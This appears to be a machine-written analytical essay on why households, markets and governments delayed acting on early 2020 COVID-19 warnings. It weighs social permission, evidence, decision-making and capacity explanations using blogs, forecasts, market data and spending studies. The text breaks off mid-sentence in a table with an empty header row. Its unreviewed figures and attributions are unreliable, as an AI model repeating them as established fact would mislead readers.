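# Early 2020 COVID-19 responses as a test of social permission to act on warnings

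## What does it mean to say that people waited for permission to act?

In the first days of January 2020, researchers identified the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, which was spreading from the Chinese city of Wuhan. By 2 February China had counted about 17,000 cases, doctors had confirmed others in Europe and the United States, and the World Health Organization had declared a global emergency. Most households, firms and governments in Europe and North America still did little until March, when nearly all of them acted within about two weeks. The news had been public throughout. One explanation for the delay is that people were waiting for someone to tell them it was all right to worry.

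Jacob Falkovich (2020) made this argument in *Seeing the Smoke*, which he published on his blog on 27 February, while the delay was still going on. The essay opens by listing what the virus might do to the reader: spoil travel plans, sink investments, bring on severe illness, or kill an elderly relative. He wrote that being seen to do something about the virus before you had permission would be worse than all of these. He granted that people have trouble with exponential growth, but thought they are extremely good at not looking odd in front of their peers, and that the wish to avoid looking odd outweighs most other incentives. In his view, journalists would rather miss the story of the decade, and traders would rather miss out on a fortune, than look like alarmists.

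His own precautions were modest. Around 17 February he sold 10% of his stocks and began buying respirators and beans. By the time he wrote, he had a month of necessities at home and had held off booking flights for a trip in April. He claimed no expertise or inside information, only that he cared a little less than most people about seeming foolish. He told his readers they now had his permission to prepare, and that he would be the person who stands up first. He made no factual case for preparing, since anyone who wanted facts could find them. Instead, he offered his reputation. If the virus came to little, readers who had stocked up could point to someone who had looked sillier.

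Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, highlighted Falkovich's essay there and wrote that his main takeaway was "you have social permission to worry if you think it's appropriate". A reader in Australia said the essay was the first thing that made them take the virus seriously, because they had assumed there was nothing to worry about if the markets were calm. This reader had taken other people's calm as information rather than hiding a fear, though the two are easy to confuse.

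### The fire alarm

The idea behind the essay comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who asked in 2017 what a fire alarm is for. The obvious answer is that it tells people about a fire. Yudkowsky thought this could not be the main thing, because most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire, yet people walk out for an alarm and dither over smoke. His answer was that the alarm makes it acceptable to leave. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so nobody loses face by heading for the exit. He added that people misread their own hesitation. They believe they are unsure about the fire, when what holds them in their seats is the thought of how they would look. (His subject was advanced AI, for which he expected no such alarm.)

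He relied on an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it.

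How much of this carries over to an epidemic depends on why the students stayed put, which the experiment shows less clearly than it seems to. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, separated two mechanisms in a reply to Yudkowsky. One is embarrassment, in which people show less fear because they expect others to judge them for it. She called this the "fear shame hypothesis" and tentatively accepted it. The other is inference, in which a student sees two relaxed neighbours and concludes that the smoke is probably harmless. By her account, Latané and Darley leaned towards a version of the second. The two can also reinforce each other. If everyone looks calmer than they feel, and everyone judges the danger by how calm the others look, the whole room ends up less worried than its members would have been alone.

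Grace was more doubtful that the alarm itself makes people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then readily followed a person in a vest. She suspected that alarms empty dormitories and schools largely because an authority will make trouble for anyone who stays. Elsewhere, she thought, groups escape danger in small steps. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, someone else gets up to look, and each step makes the next a bit less embarrassing.

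If Yudkowsky is right about how permission works, one unmistakable public signal in 2020 should have led many people who had been holding back to act at once, whereas Grace's view implies that concern should have built up over weeks, faster in some circles than in others. She listed Covid among the dangers for which she could name no single alarm, only waves of rising and falling concern that differed greatly between individuals.

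### Permission and authorisation

Social permission is a sign from other people or from an authority that acting on a danger will not bring ridicule or blame. It comes in degrees, and almost anyone can give some of it, including a friend who has already stocked up on food, a newspaper columnist or an employer who sends a memo. The sign need not contain any news about the danger or mention fear. Grace gives the example of a person whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first whiff of smoke. The person who takes her out looks dutiful, whatever they privately think about the smoke. An employer who asks staff to work from home similarly lets them avoid a danger without looking afraid.

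Legal authorisation is different from social permission, although everyday speech calls both "permission". Falkovich needed nobody's authorisation to stock his cupboard. American hospitals did need it to test their patients for the virus, and Falkovich mentioned a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, who had explained that a legal technicality barred them from doing so. Approval from colleagues would not have helped those hospitals. A mayor might have the opposite problem if she had full legal power to call off a parade but good reason to expect that the town would laugh at her.

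The means to act and the social permission to act are easy to confuse because governments often grant them together. When a government declares an emergency, it can release money and powers, and it also signals to the public that alarm is now acceptable. An organisation that acts the next morning may have been waiting for either.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Falkovich's view, the *social explanation*, is that people delayed because acting before others would have looked foolish. If this is true in its simplest form, people who already believed in the danger would have held back mainly where others could see them. Each person would have taken private precautions, such as selling shares or filling a freezer, before visible ones, such as wearing a mask or cancelling a party. Action would also have come in clusters, with many people acting soon after a few others did, even when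 nothing new had come out about the virus.

A reader of the essay commented that they doubted Falkovich's circle had any special skill. Falkovich belonged to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in sound reasoning. Many of them were talking about the virus in January and February, so worrying about it was not odd among them. If the reader was right, people should have acted early where those around them approved, and their personal courage mattered less than Falkovich supposed.

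His remark about traders fits the theory badly. Selling shares is one of the most private precautions a person can take, and a trader who is early and right profits from everyone else's slowness, so fear of ridicule should have held traders back least. Falkovich also reported the answers Yudkowsky got when he asked on Twitter in mid-February how markets should be reacting. Most people agreed that the markets ought to be alarmed and were not, but most then decided to trust the markets over their own judgement. They were deferring to a source they thought was better informed, which need not involve embarrassment.

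It fits better with the *evidence explanation*, that people delayed because the available evidence left the danger uncertain. If that is right, people who had no ridicule to fear, especially anonymous forecasters and traders, should also have been late. Scott Alexander's (2020) essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives two examples. On 20 February the "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had selected for their skill at prediction, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later. The actual number was higher. The US stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Alexander concluded that the scale of the pandemic was hard to foresee in mid-February, when there was still time to act.

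Alexander also asked why, if the disaster had been easy to predict, neither he nor nearly all of his readers had publicly and flatly predicted it, when doing so would have won them bragging rights for life. This argument is weaker than the one from forecasters, because fear of looking foolish would also have kept people silent in public. Alexander says he began preparing, half-heartedly, in mid-February and recommended it to his readers about two weeks later, in early March. We would expect private action to come before public action if the social explanation were right, but one man's half-hearted preparation is weak evidence, and a person who thought the risk real but small might have behaved in the same way.

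Alexander mainly argued for a different view, the *decision explanation*, in which people saw a real chance of disaster but treated any chance below one half as a reason to do nothing. He had once surveyed a forum devoted to reasoning about probability, where a surprising number of members had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope of later revival. Frequent users, many of whom had signed up, put the chance of its working at 12%, slightly below the 15% given by a control group with no interest in the procedure. He thought the groups differed in how they responded to a small chance. The control group stopped at "probably not", while the people who signed up weighed a small chance of an enormous benefit against the price.

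He thought the same had happened with the virus. In his view, the people on Twitter who saw it coming gave a pandemic the same probability as the epidemiologists did, but reacted to it differently. A forecaster named Liptay told the online magazine UnHerd that governments did not need to have seen the pandemic coming, but should have acted on it anyway. The article compares this to Russian roulette, which most people decline to play even though the chance of surviving a turn is 83%.

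Suppose a precaution costs *c*, the disaster has probability *p*, and having taken the precaution would be worth *b* if the disaster came. The precaution is worth taking, on average, when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. Falkovich put the price of a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100. At a 10% chance of a serious outbreak, buying the supplies makes sense if they would be worth more than $1,000 to the household in an outbreak. At a 3% chance, they would have to be worth more than about $3,300. The true thresholds are lower, since people can eat the food whatever happens. Somebody who rounds every chance below one half down to zero would see no reason to buy the supplies as a precaution at either probability.

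The decision explanation therefore predicts that people knew of stated probabilities high enough to justify precautions and did not act on them. At least one such probability was public. Sammy Martin, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Falkovich's essay, noted that the forecasting site Metaculus then gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people. That does not contradict the superforecasters' 3%, which concerned the number of cases on a fixed date about four weeks ahead. An outbreak could easily fall short of that number on that date and still become a catastrophe later. It is much harder to establish whether anyone in a position to act had a figure like 19% in mind, and without that evidence the explanation remains a guess about how people think.

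The word "allowed" in Alexander's essay also blurs his own distinction. He says he can only make sense of the delay as a mindset in which people are "not allowed" to entertain an idea until they have proof. If this rule is a habit of thought, it should operate in private too, and people who follow it won't have stocked up on supplies at home. But if colleagues and newspapers enforce the rule with mockery, Alexander's explanation is the same as Falkovich's.

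The *capacity explanation* is that people delayed because they lacked the means, plans or legal authority to act. If it is correct, there should be people and institutions that tried to act and could not, such as laboratories barred from testing, officials whose requests got no result, and workers who could not afford to stay at home. A commenter on Falkovich's essay pointed out that many American workers cannot take time off and delay seeing a doctor until they are very ill. Another sign would be people acting within days of a barrier being removed, whether or not others still ridiculed them for it.

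Earlier inaction can contribute to shortages, though. In *America is used to blaming individuals for systemic problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) recalled that he had not been calling for a billion test kits in January, which he attributed partly to a habit of thinking about individuals rather than systems. The country may have lacked testing capacity in March partly because too few people demanded tests in January, and explaining why they did not requires returning to the other three explanations.

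So all four explanations can be true at once, in one country and even in one person. A health official might think the risk is modest, round it down, dread the headlines if she is wrong, and have no budget for masks. If Yudkowsky is right that people mistake embarrassment for doubt, fear of ridicule would also shape what they sincerely believe, and they would skip stocking up at home as well as wearing a mask in public. The social explanation could still be true, but we could no longer test it by comparing private and visible action, and from outside it would look much like the evidence explanation.

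The prediction that people acted after others had acted, and without new evidence, is the hardest to check because evidence and social signals so often arrived on the same day. Falkovich's essay is an example. A later review of it on LessWrong found that the New York Times had run 108 articles on the virus in the five days up to the essay's publication, many of them conceding that a pandemic was coming. The US stock market fell by about 7% that week. The reviewer judged the essay roughly in step with the press. Someone who bought rice on 28 February might have been responding to Falkovich's permission, to reports of the virus spreading inside the United States, or to the falling market, which was both information and a sign that serious people were now afraid. Dates alone cannot separate these causes. Comparisons within a single day can reveal more, such as between what one person did in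 private and in public, or between how two organisations with different audiences responded to the same news.

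## What could be known about the virus before mid-March 2020?

The evidence explanation depends on what a person outside China could have read on a given day. By the last week of January, anyone who looked could learn that the virus spread between people and that stopping it would take drastic measures. It was much harder to tell what share of infected people would die, or whether quarantine would stop the virus as it had stopped SARS, a related virus that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003.

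### The first four weeks

On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia, seven of them severe, among people with ties to one seafood market. HPSC's *Pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan city, China* (2020), a notice from Ireland's disease surveillance centre, reported that the Chinese authorities had found no spread between people. On 5 January, WHO (2020) issued its first public report, which covered the 44 patients reported by 3 January. Eleven were severely ill, and the cause was still unknown. WHO thought so many hospital cases in one place called for prudence, but advised against any restriction on travel. In its 12 January update, *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), WHO still linked the outbreak to the market and said it was reassured by the quality of the Chinese investigation.

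Two days later the message was more mixed. WHO (2020) records that its officials told a press briefing on 14 January that limited spread between people was "certainly possible". On the same day, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of such spread. Inside China, national health officials were warning of a major public health event on a closed conference call, according to Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. People abroad did not hear that warning, and the weak evidence available to them is enough to explain the limited response in these first three weeks.

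On 20 January 2020, Zhong Nanshan, the respiratory physician who led China's expert team, confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. He said that two people in Guangdong province had caught it from relatives who had been to Wuhan, and that medical staff had caught it too, according to a state news agency text in Yicai Global's *China Confirms Human-to-Human Transmission of 2019-nCoV* (2020). Associated Press' *Human-to-human transmission confirmed in China coronavirus* (2020) reported the news in English the same day. On 23 January China stopped traffic in and out of Wuhan, a city of about eleven million people, and later told residents to stay at home. The lockdown was itself evidence of the threat, because officials who probably knew more than they had published had accepted enormous disruption to slow the virus down.

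### How fast it spread

On 25 January, Imai, Cori and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London estimated in *Transmissibility of 2019-nCoV* that each infected person in Wuhan had infected 2.6 others on average up to 18 January, with a range of 1.5 to 3.5.

In January 2020, researchers at Imperial College London could not count infections directly, because most people with the virus had never been tested. They had already used the volume of international travel from Wuhan to estimate that the city had about 4,000 cases, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. They then simulated thousands of epidemics to find how many people each case would have to infect, on average, for half of the simulations to reach 4,000 cases by 18 January. That number was 2.6 if 40 people had first caught the virus from animals, and 1.7 if 200 had. The virus would die out by itself only if they assumed the smallest plausible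 outbreak and the largest number of animal infections, and took the most optimistic reading of the simulations.

If each case infects *R* others, an outbreak shrinks only when people prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections. When *R* is 2.6, that is 62%, which is why Imai and colleagues wrote that control measures had to block "well over 60%" of transmission. Their central estimate assumed 8.4 days between rounds of infection, so five rounds take six weeks. The table shows what the two ends of their range would mean over those six weeks if nobody did anything.

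| New infections per case | Share of transmission to block | Growth in new infections over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | about 8 times |
| 2.6 | 62% | about 120 times |
| 3.5 | 71% | about 525 times |

A reader in late January who took the estimate seriously could expect an unchecked outbreak to be far bigger by early March, but could not tell whether it would be 8 times bigger or 500. StatsChat's *Coronavirus news* (2020), posted on a New Zealand statistics blog on 26 January, summarised the Imperial paper by saying that an epidemic was clearly spreading in China and that "basically nothing else is clear".

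Experts with better access were not much better informed. SPI-M-O (2024), the group of epidemic modellers that advised the British government, concluded on 27 January 2020 that it had too little evidence to estimate a reasonable worst case, and that planners should use the one for pandemic influenza for now. The modellers also expected accurate estimates only weeks after widespread outbreaks in Britain or a similar country, so a government that waited for them would already have an epidemic when they arrived. Their paper became public years later, through the UK's Covid inquiry.

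### How deadly it was

By 24 January China had reported 26 deaths among just over 900 cases, a little under 3%. Imai and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable estimate of the fatality ratio. Dividing deaths by known cases can overstate the ratio because it leaves out people with mild illness who never get tested. It can also understate the ratio, since some patients who are still ill will later die.

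Much larger samples did not remove the problem. *Characteristics of and Important Lessons From the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Outbreak* (2020), a summary in the medical journal JAMA of Chinese records up to 11 February, gives a fatality rate of 2.3% among 44,672 confirmed cases. The WHO-China Joint Mission, a team of 25 experts who worked in China from 16 to 24 February, found a rate of 3.8% in a report that WHO (2020) issued on 28 February. The rate was 5.8% in Wuhan and 0.7% in the rest of the country. It was 17.3% among people who fell ill in the first ten days of January and 0.7% among those who fell ill from 1 February, though many in this later group had not yet had time to recover or die.

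The mission also looked for a large pool of mild cases that doctors had missed, and saw little sign of one. Of about 320,000 screenings at fever clinics in Guangdong, 0.14% were positive. Laboratories there found the virus in one of more than 15,000 samples from patients with flu-like or severe respiratory illness in the first half of January.

These figures left some room for hope, though less than the spread between them suggests. In mid-February a Harvard epidemiologist told the Wall Street Journal that a global pandemic was likely and that, if one came, 40% to 70% of people would probably be infected within a year. Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19* quoted him to a wider public. In a country of 60 million people, a 40% infection rate and a 0.7% fatality rate would mean 168,000 deaths. If doctors had missed four out of five infections even outside Wuhan, the true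 fatality rate would be 0.14% and the toll about 34,000. Nobody could say in February which toll was closer to the truth, but even the lower one would be a disaster.

### Whether it would go the way of SARS

By 9 February the new virus had killed more people than SARS, according to the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2020). It was still unclear whether other countries could contain it. Governments had stopped SARS by finding sick people and isolating them. In comments that the Science Media Centre collected in January, one British expert took the experience with SARS and MERS as proof that the country could manage such a threat, but warned against complacency.

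The early cases abroad seemed to support this. On 30 January, when WHO declared an international emergency, there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, none fatal, and only eight showed person-to-person spread outside China. Thailand's first case had come more than two weeks earlier, and no outbreak had followed. Some careful amateurs following the virus found this reassuring.

The quiet few weeks abroad were weaker evidence than they seemed, because they could mean either that containment was working or that, by chance, imported cases had not yet set off sustained spread. In the Imperial paper, Imai and colleagues had already assumed, from experience with SARS, that most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. In their model the chance that a case infects no one is (1 + *R*/*k*)<sup>−*k*</sup>, where a small *k* means very uneven spread. With their central values of 2.6 and 0.16,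 this comes to about 63%. A traveller who brought the virus home would therefore usually pass it to nobody, even in a pandemic that would become very bad, and health workers were also isolating the travellers they found.

It was important to know whether people without symptoms could spread the virus, because isolating only the sick would then do little to stop it. Imai and colleagues had already mentioned reports of mild but infectious cases, which were not a feature of SARS. On 4 February, WHO officials said that people without symptoms might shed virus, but that more detailed studies were needed to show how often this happened and whether it led to infections. A University of Washington digest of new research, dated about two weeks later, describes a modelling study that found no strong evidence of such spread but could not rule it out.

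The outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess was the closest thing to an experiment. Japan quarantined the ship at Yokohama in early February with about 3,700 people aboard and eventually tested most of them, whether or not they had symptoms. By 20 February more than 600 had tested positive, about half of whom had no symptoms at the time. In the same few days, the Joint Mission wrote that infection without any symptoms at any stage was relatively rare and not a major driver of the epidemic, because most people who had no symptoms when Chinese doctors identified them later developed some. Both findings were public, and a reader could reasonably have believed either. WHO did not report evidence of transmission from people without symptoms until 2 April, when much of Europe and the United States was already under lockdown.

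The mission reported that new cases in China had fallen from 2,478 to 409 a day in two weeks, and it judged the decline to be real. But it credited the decline to containment measures that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" to take. "Materially" corresponds to the capacity explanation, while "mindset" could cover any of the other three.

By late February the virus was spreading in Italy. Doctors in Lombardy found a cluster of cases on 21 February among people who had not been to China, and the government sealed off eleven towns over the next two days. By 1 March Italy had more than 1,000 confirmed cases. Waiting had been reasonable because people believed that rich countries with good hospitals would catch every imported case in time, and that was now hard to believe. Most precautions in western Europe and the United States were still two or three weeks away.

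### Forecasters with little to lose

Someone with a reputation to protect might have read all this, worried, and kept quiet. Superforecasters have less reason to keep quiet, because their estimates are pooled into a group figure, where nobody can mock them individually, and they are scored only on accuracy. If the danger had been plain to anyone free of social pressure, it should have been plain to them.

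On 20 February, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance that more than 200,000 cases would be reported by 20 March, which therefore looks like good support for the evidence explanation. They saw no reason to revise the forecast two weeks later, according to *It's the ignorance, stupid*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk and evidence. Good Judgment Open (2020) closed the public version of the question on 19 March, when the WHO count had passed 200,000. Time magazine presented the same forecast as a near success, since the superforecasters had expected between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March and the count passed the top of that range a day early.

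On 20 February China had about 75,000 cases and was adding fewer each day. The rest of the world had about 1,000, over half of them from the Diamond Princess. For the world total to pass 200,000 within a month, the count outside China would have to double roughly every four days. It had doubled about every six days since 4 February, when it stood at 176. At that pace the world total on 20 March would have been a little over 100,000, well inside the range that the superforecasters favoured. As a forecast of reported cases, their 3% chance of passing 200,000 was probably too confident but not foolish. It did not allow for countries that found few cases because they tested few people, and whose counts would jump once they tested more. For the rest of February, the count outside China doubled in under four days.

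Their forecast of 13 March is harder to defend. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly note from a political risk consultancy, reported that the chance of cases passing 200,000 by 20 March had risen to only 13%. WHO had counted 125,288 cases by 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before. The consultancy estimated that this rate would lead to around 190,000 by the 20th, though it added that faster growth could easily push the count past 200,000. This estimate assumes that the count grows by a similar number each day. If it had instead grown by about 6% each day, it would have ended just short of 200,000, which puts the chance of passing that number close to even. So the forecasters, whom Tetlock had picked for their skill with probabilities, were late partly because they handled growth poorly.

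The consultancy also attributed the rise to 13% to WHO's 11 March announcement that the outbreak was a pandemic. The announcement added little to what the daily counts had already shown about the virus. If it influenced the forecasters, they were following an authority, though they may reasonably have expected it to lead governments to test more people.

Other forecasters also expected trouble on too small a scale. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February and concerned the death toll on 1 June. Its highest available answer was "More than 5,500", a level the toll reached on 15 March. Superforecasters put the chance of an American recession at 18% in January and 36% in March, according to Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020*. Economists later dated the start of that recession to February.

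Metaculus users did well on short-range questions. In Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020), which opened on 7 February, the final median forecast for 2 March was 7,850 cases, and the actual count was 9,170. Tamay's *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported* (2020) asked for the world total on the same day, and the community's median of 94,100 was close to the actual 89,197. But forecasters could revise their answers until 1 March, so these medians are weak evidence of what they believed in early February.

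Some people estimated the probability of very bad outcomes early on. In late January, a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, spent several hours reading about the virus. He put the chance that it would kill more than 50 million people within a year above 2%. Taken literally, a 2% chance of 50 million deaths is an expected toll of a million. Commenters on his post found a similar figure on the forecasting site Metaculus, about 3% for more than 100 million deaths. Another reader offered an even-money bet that confirmed deaths would stay below 10,000 throughout 2020, but about a week later he put the chance that they would exceed that number at 60%.

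The man who wrote the post had an audience and knew that he would sound alarmist. Almost two years later, he recalled that he had kept silent for a while because hardly anyone on respectable forums was predicting anything big. This is a social explanation for his silence, though his memory may be inaccurate. He also came to think that most calm people had no view at all of how the virus would spread, rather than having studied it and concluded that it was harmless. If he is right, widespread calm in January is poor evidence that the facts were reassuring.

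### What share prices add

Traders had examined the evidence about the virus, or at least were paid to. They could sell privately and at a profit, so if prices were slow to fall, it would most likely be because traders did not expect a disaster.

Stock prices reacted late, given what was known in January. The Dow Jones index peaked on 12 February and the broader S&P 500 on 19 February. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* treats the fall of 20 February as a sign of mild inconvenience and puts the real plunge in mid-March, but prices fell faster than that. By 28 February, a week after the news from Lombardy, the S&P 500 had fallen about 13% from its peak, and by 23 March it was down about a third.

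Some share prices also reacted to the virus before the index fell. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, the economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner (2020) compared the shares of American firms week by week. From late January, the shares of firms that did a lot of business abroad, above all with China, fell behind the rest. When the virus reached Europe and the United States, investors began to avoid firms with heavy debts and little cash. So traders were already responding to the virus in January, but they treated it as a problem for Chinese factories and customers, which was reasonable for anyone who expected it to follow the same course as SARS. This pattern supports the evidence explanation better than the index's late fall does, because it shows people with money at stake following the news and drawing a limited conclusion from it.

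One reply is that traders copy one another too. They may do so because they think the price is the best available summary of what everyone knows, as the people who answered Yudkowsky in February did. That can keep a whole market wrong for weeks while the facts are public, but the traders are acting on a belief, not avoiding embarrassment. Fund managers are different because they answer to clients. A manager who sells in January and then watches the market rise for a month has to explain her decision to them, while losing a third of their money is easier to explain if all her rivals did the same.

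This second kind of copying makes the social explanation relevant where it had seemed irrelevant, and it probably explains some of the delay. I doubt it explains most of the delay, given who was free to ignore it.

People trading their own money had no clients to answer to and could have sold at record prices in early February. Some did, including Falkovich on a small scale, but too few to move the market. Apart from any ridicule, early sellers also faced a financial cost, because betting against a market loses money for as long as it keeps rising.

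A bigger weakness of the market test is that share prices are a poor gauge of small risks. If traders on 19 February had seen a 10% chance of the crash that followed, prices should have been only about 3% lower, too little to notice in a market that had been climbing for months. Record highs are therefore consistent with a general belief that a crash was possible, though not that it was likely. Share prices also reflect profits rather than deaths. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020, with the pandemic far from over, so an investor could have expected many deaths and still kept her shares.

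Market prices support the explanation that people did not act because the evidence was weak, but only up to about 20 February. In the following week investors sold heavily, in private and for profit, on public news. Most employers, event organisers and governments in western Europe and the United States took about two more weeks to act, and weak evidence explains that delay much less well than it explains inaction in the seven weeks before it.

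## Did individuals hold back for fear of looking foolish?

In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, a blog post of 30 March 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson apologised to a friend whose parents now both had COVID-19. She had emailed him on 4 February to ask how careful she should be about the coronavirus, and two minutes later he had replied that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. In the post, he drafted the reply he wished he had sent, several paragraphs in capital letters telling her to get her parents somewhere safe, cancel all travel, stock up on food and sell her shares. He added that he would never have sent such an email. In the comments he described himself as "too fearful of embarrassment to serve as a reliable early warning system".

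He thinks fear of looking foolish explains why he held back, but the dates he gives support that explanation less strongly than his conclusion does.

### What people said about themselves

Aaronson had no fear to hide on 4 February. By his own account, he hadn't thought about the virus until his friend emailed him, and on subjects outside his field he had always taken his cues from mainstream authorities. He told her what he took to be the sensible view. Embarrassment could only have played a part later. By mid-to-late February, several of his smartest friends were panicking, and he accepted that millions of people might die. Someone who feared ridicule above all would have kept this to himself and quietly bought supplies. Aaronson instead wrote on Facebook that millions might die, but took a few more weeks to feel and act as if it were true.

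One of his readers described the same gap. In late January this reader was saying that everyone in the world would eventually catch the virus, yet did not consider moving any investments into cash. On 9 March the reader asked friends on social media how many Americans would die of it in 2020. If everyone in the country caught it and 1% died, the total would be about 3 million. That sounded crazy, so the reader put down 30,000 and admitted in the post to "chickening out". About 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 that year. The reader was right to doubt the 3 million figure, which was about nine times too high, but overcorrected to one that was about twelve times too low.

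Fear of sounding crazy in front of friends may explain the 30,000, but not the investments, which no friend could see. The reader's own explanation was a feeling that someone would rescue everybody. None of the four explanations fully accounts for a person who thinks disaster nearly certain, says so, and changes nothing at home, though the smoke-filled room may come closest. Aaronson and his reader estimated the danger from arithmetic and worried friends, but they may have judged how urgently to act from everyone else's calm. If so, other people held them back without their fearing anyone's opinion.

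Another reader's behavior fits the social explanation better. This person was mildly concerned in late January and had basic supplies at home by mid-February, but later regretted not warning friends and relatives.

Only one of these accounts includes an episode of ridicule. At a faculty lunch in mid-February, an academic mentioned talk of cancelling the American Physical Society's March meeting and said it seemed a good idea. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of the department told the whole table that this was "fear-mongering". (The society cancelled the meeting about two weeks later.) Fear of being laughed at had not stopped the academic from speaking, but anyone at the table with similar worries had now seen a colleague laughed at and rebuked for voicing them.

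All of these people wrote at the end of March, when they knew how things had turned out, and people tend to remember their past beliefs as more accurate than they were. It is also more comfortable to say "I knew, but I was embarrassed" than "I never gave it a thought", though Aaronson admitted to both. He had also long resented SneerClub, an online forum that makes fun of rationalists, and he blamed his failure to warn his friend properly on his fear of that kind of mockery.

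Such posts also come from a self-selected group. David Karger, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked how many unreliable people had been wrong about the virus, since somebody's random guess always comes true. Confessions have the same problem, because a person who kept quiet about some earlier scare that came to nothing had no reason to apologise. These accounts are good evidence that embarrassment held some people back, but almost no evidence of how many.

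### How much ridicule there was

A fear of ridicule is more plausible if people were actually ridiculed. In the essay that Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) carried in April, Alexander charged that the media had "actively mocked and condescended to anyone who did sound a warning".

Falkovich's example was a 13 February story on Recode, the technology section of the news site Vox, whose headline described the tech industry as "terrified" of the coronavirus. The story reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley investment firm, had put up a sign at its entrance asking visitors not to shake hands. According to Stanford Global Health's summary (2020), the story contrasted the industry's worry with local officials' statements that the virus was contained for now, and quoted an infectious disease physician.

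The story fairly reported what people were doing and what officials were saying. But the officials were mistaken. In April a medical examiner found that a woman in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, had died of COVID-19 on 6 February. A reporter could hardly have known that, because the testing rules then made such cases almost impossible to detect. Falkovich called the story mockery. It at least treated worry as a curiosity, which could be enough to make a reader hesitate to refuse a handshake.

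VICE was sharper, writing that business leaders "with no medical expertise to speak of" had taken matters into their own hands. It added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, did not advise avoiding contact with people who had no symptoms. By 5 March the tone had changed. A column in The Japan Times (2020) recalled that the firm had been heckled for its sign, when it was easy to dismiss the precaution as Silicon Valley self-importance. Several American cities had since declared emergencies, and the columnist now thought technology companies' decisions were worth studying.

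Critics of the press often count reassurance as ridicule, but the two affect readers differently. On 31 January Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No", and it deleted the tweet in late March, as TheWrap's *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well* reported. The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19* points out that critics were sharing a cropped version of a longer tweet, which advertised an explanatory article. The tweet mocked nobody. If readers did nothing because they believed it, they were misinformed, which supports the evidence explanation. Their inaction would support the social explanation only if they disbelieved the tweet but feared looking foolish to colleagues who had read it.

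Liberal Currents' *Can We Afford Freedom of Press in a Pandemic?* argues that the worst one can say of many journalists who offered reassurance is that they passed on what experts then thought. If so, a worried person in February faced unkind columnists who had the authorities on their side.

Masks show how hard it is to separate fear of looking foolish from other reasons for not acting. On 2 March, Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Coronavirus* collected articles telling Americans not to wear masks, including a list of five reasons that ended with "Just don't." The CDC and the federal health department gave the same advice. When he had recently worn a respirator on a crowded train in the San Francisco area, his friends had asked whether he hadn't heard the government say that masks don't work. They thought he was misinformed, not cowardly. He accepted one official argument, that hospitals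 might run short if the public bought up the supply. An American who left a mask at home that week might have feared stares, believed the CDC, or wanted nurses to have it. In Hong Kong, by contrast, most people had been wearing masks since January.

Most awkward moments were small and left no record, but World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus* (2020), an article from early March, gave advice on how to turn down a handshake without giving offence. An adviser named Czink suggested bringing up the virus at once, so that the other person would not feel singled out. Someone already wearing gloves could keep them on and apologise for having "this coronavirus phobia", which made the precaution polite by describing it as irrational. The article also noted that people mostly shake hands with those they don't know well, while friends and family would probably forgive them for pulling back.

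Standing out did not always bring mockery. Cenedella (2022), the head of an American company, recalls holding a practice lockdown with his staff in early March. He says this seemed so strange that the Washington Post sent a reporter to follow him for the day.

### Precautions that others could not see

If fear of ridicule held people back, we would expect them to have taken private precautions before visible ones. Alexander knew several people who sold shares or bet that the market would fall while the virus was hitting China hard, which they could do without having to explain themselves to strangers.

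Bank records show a similar sequence among ordinary consumers. Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Household Spending Respond to an Epidemic?*, studied the transactions of several thousand Americans who used a savings app. Their spending rose by about half between 26 February and 11 March, as households stocked up. Spending on restaurants, air travel and public transport dropped sharply only in the middle and second half of March, which means many Americans were stocking up while they still went out to eat.

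There is also a practical reason to buy food before starting to avoid people. Stored food is useful only if you buy it before you need it, while avoiding people is useful only once some of them may be infected. On 2 March, Slate Star Codex published a rough calculation for the San Francisco Bay Area, which had 10 known cases among 8 million people. The table shows Alexander's three guesses and the chance each implied that the virus would reach a household of five in the following week.

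| Guess | Infections now | Doubling time | New infections in a week | Risk to the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
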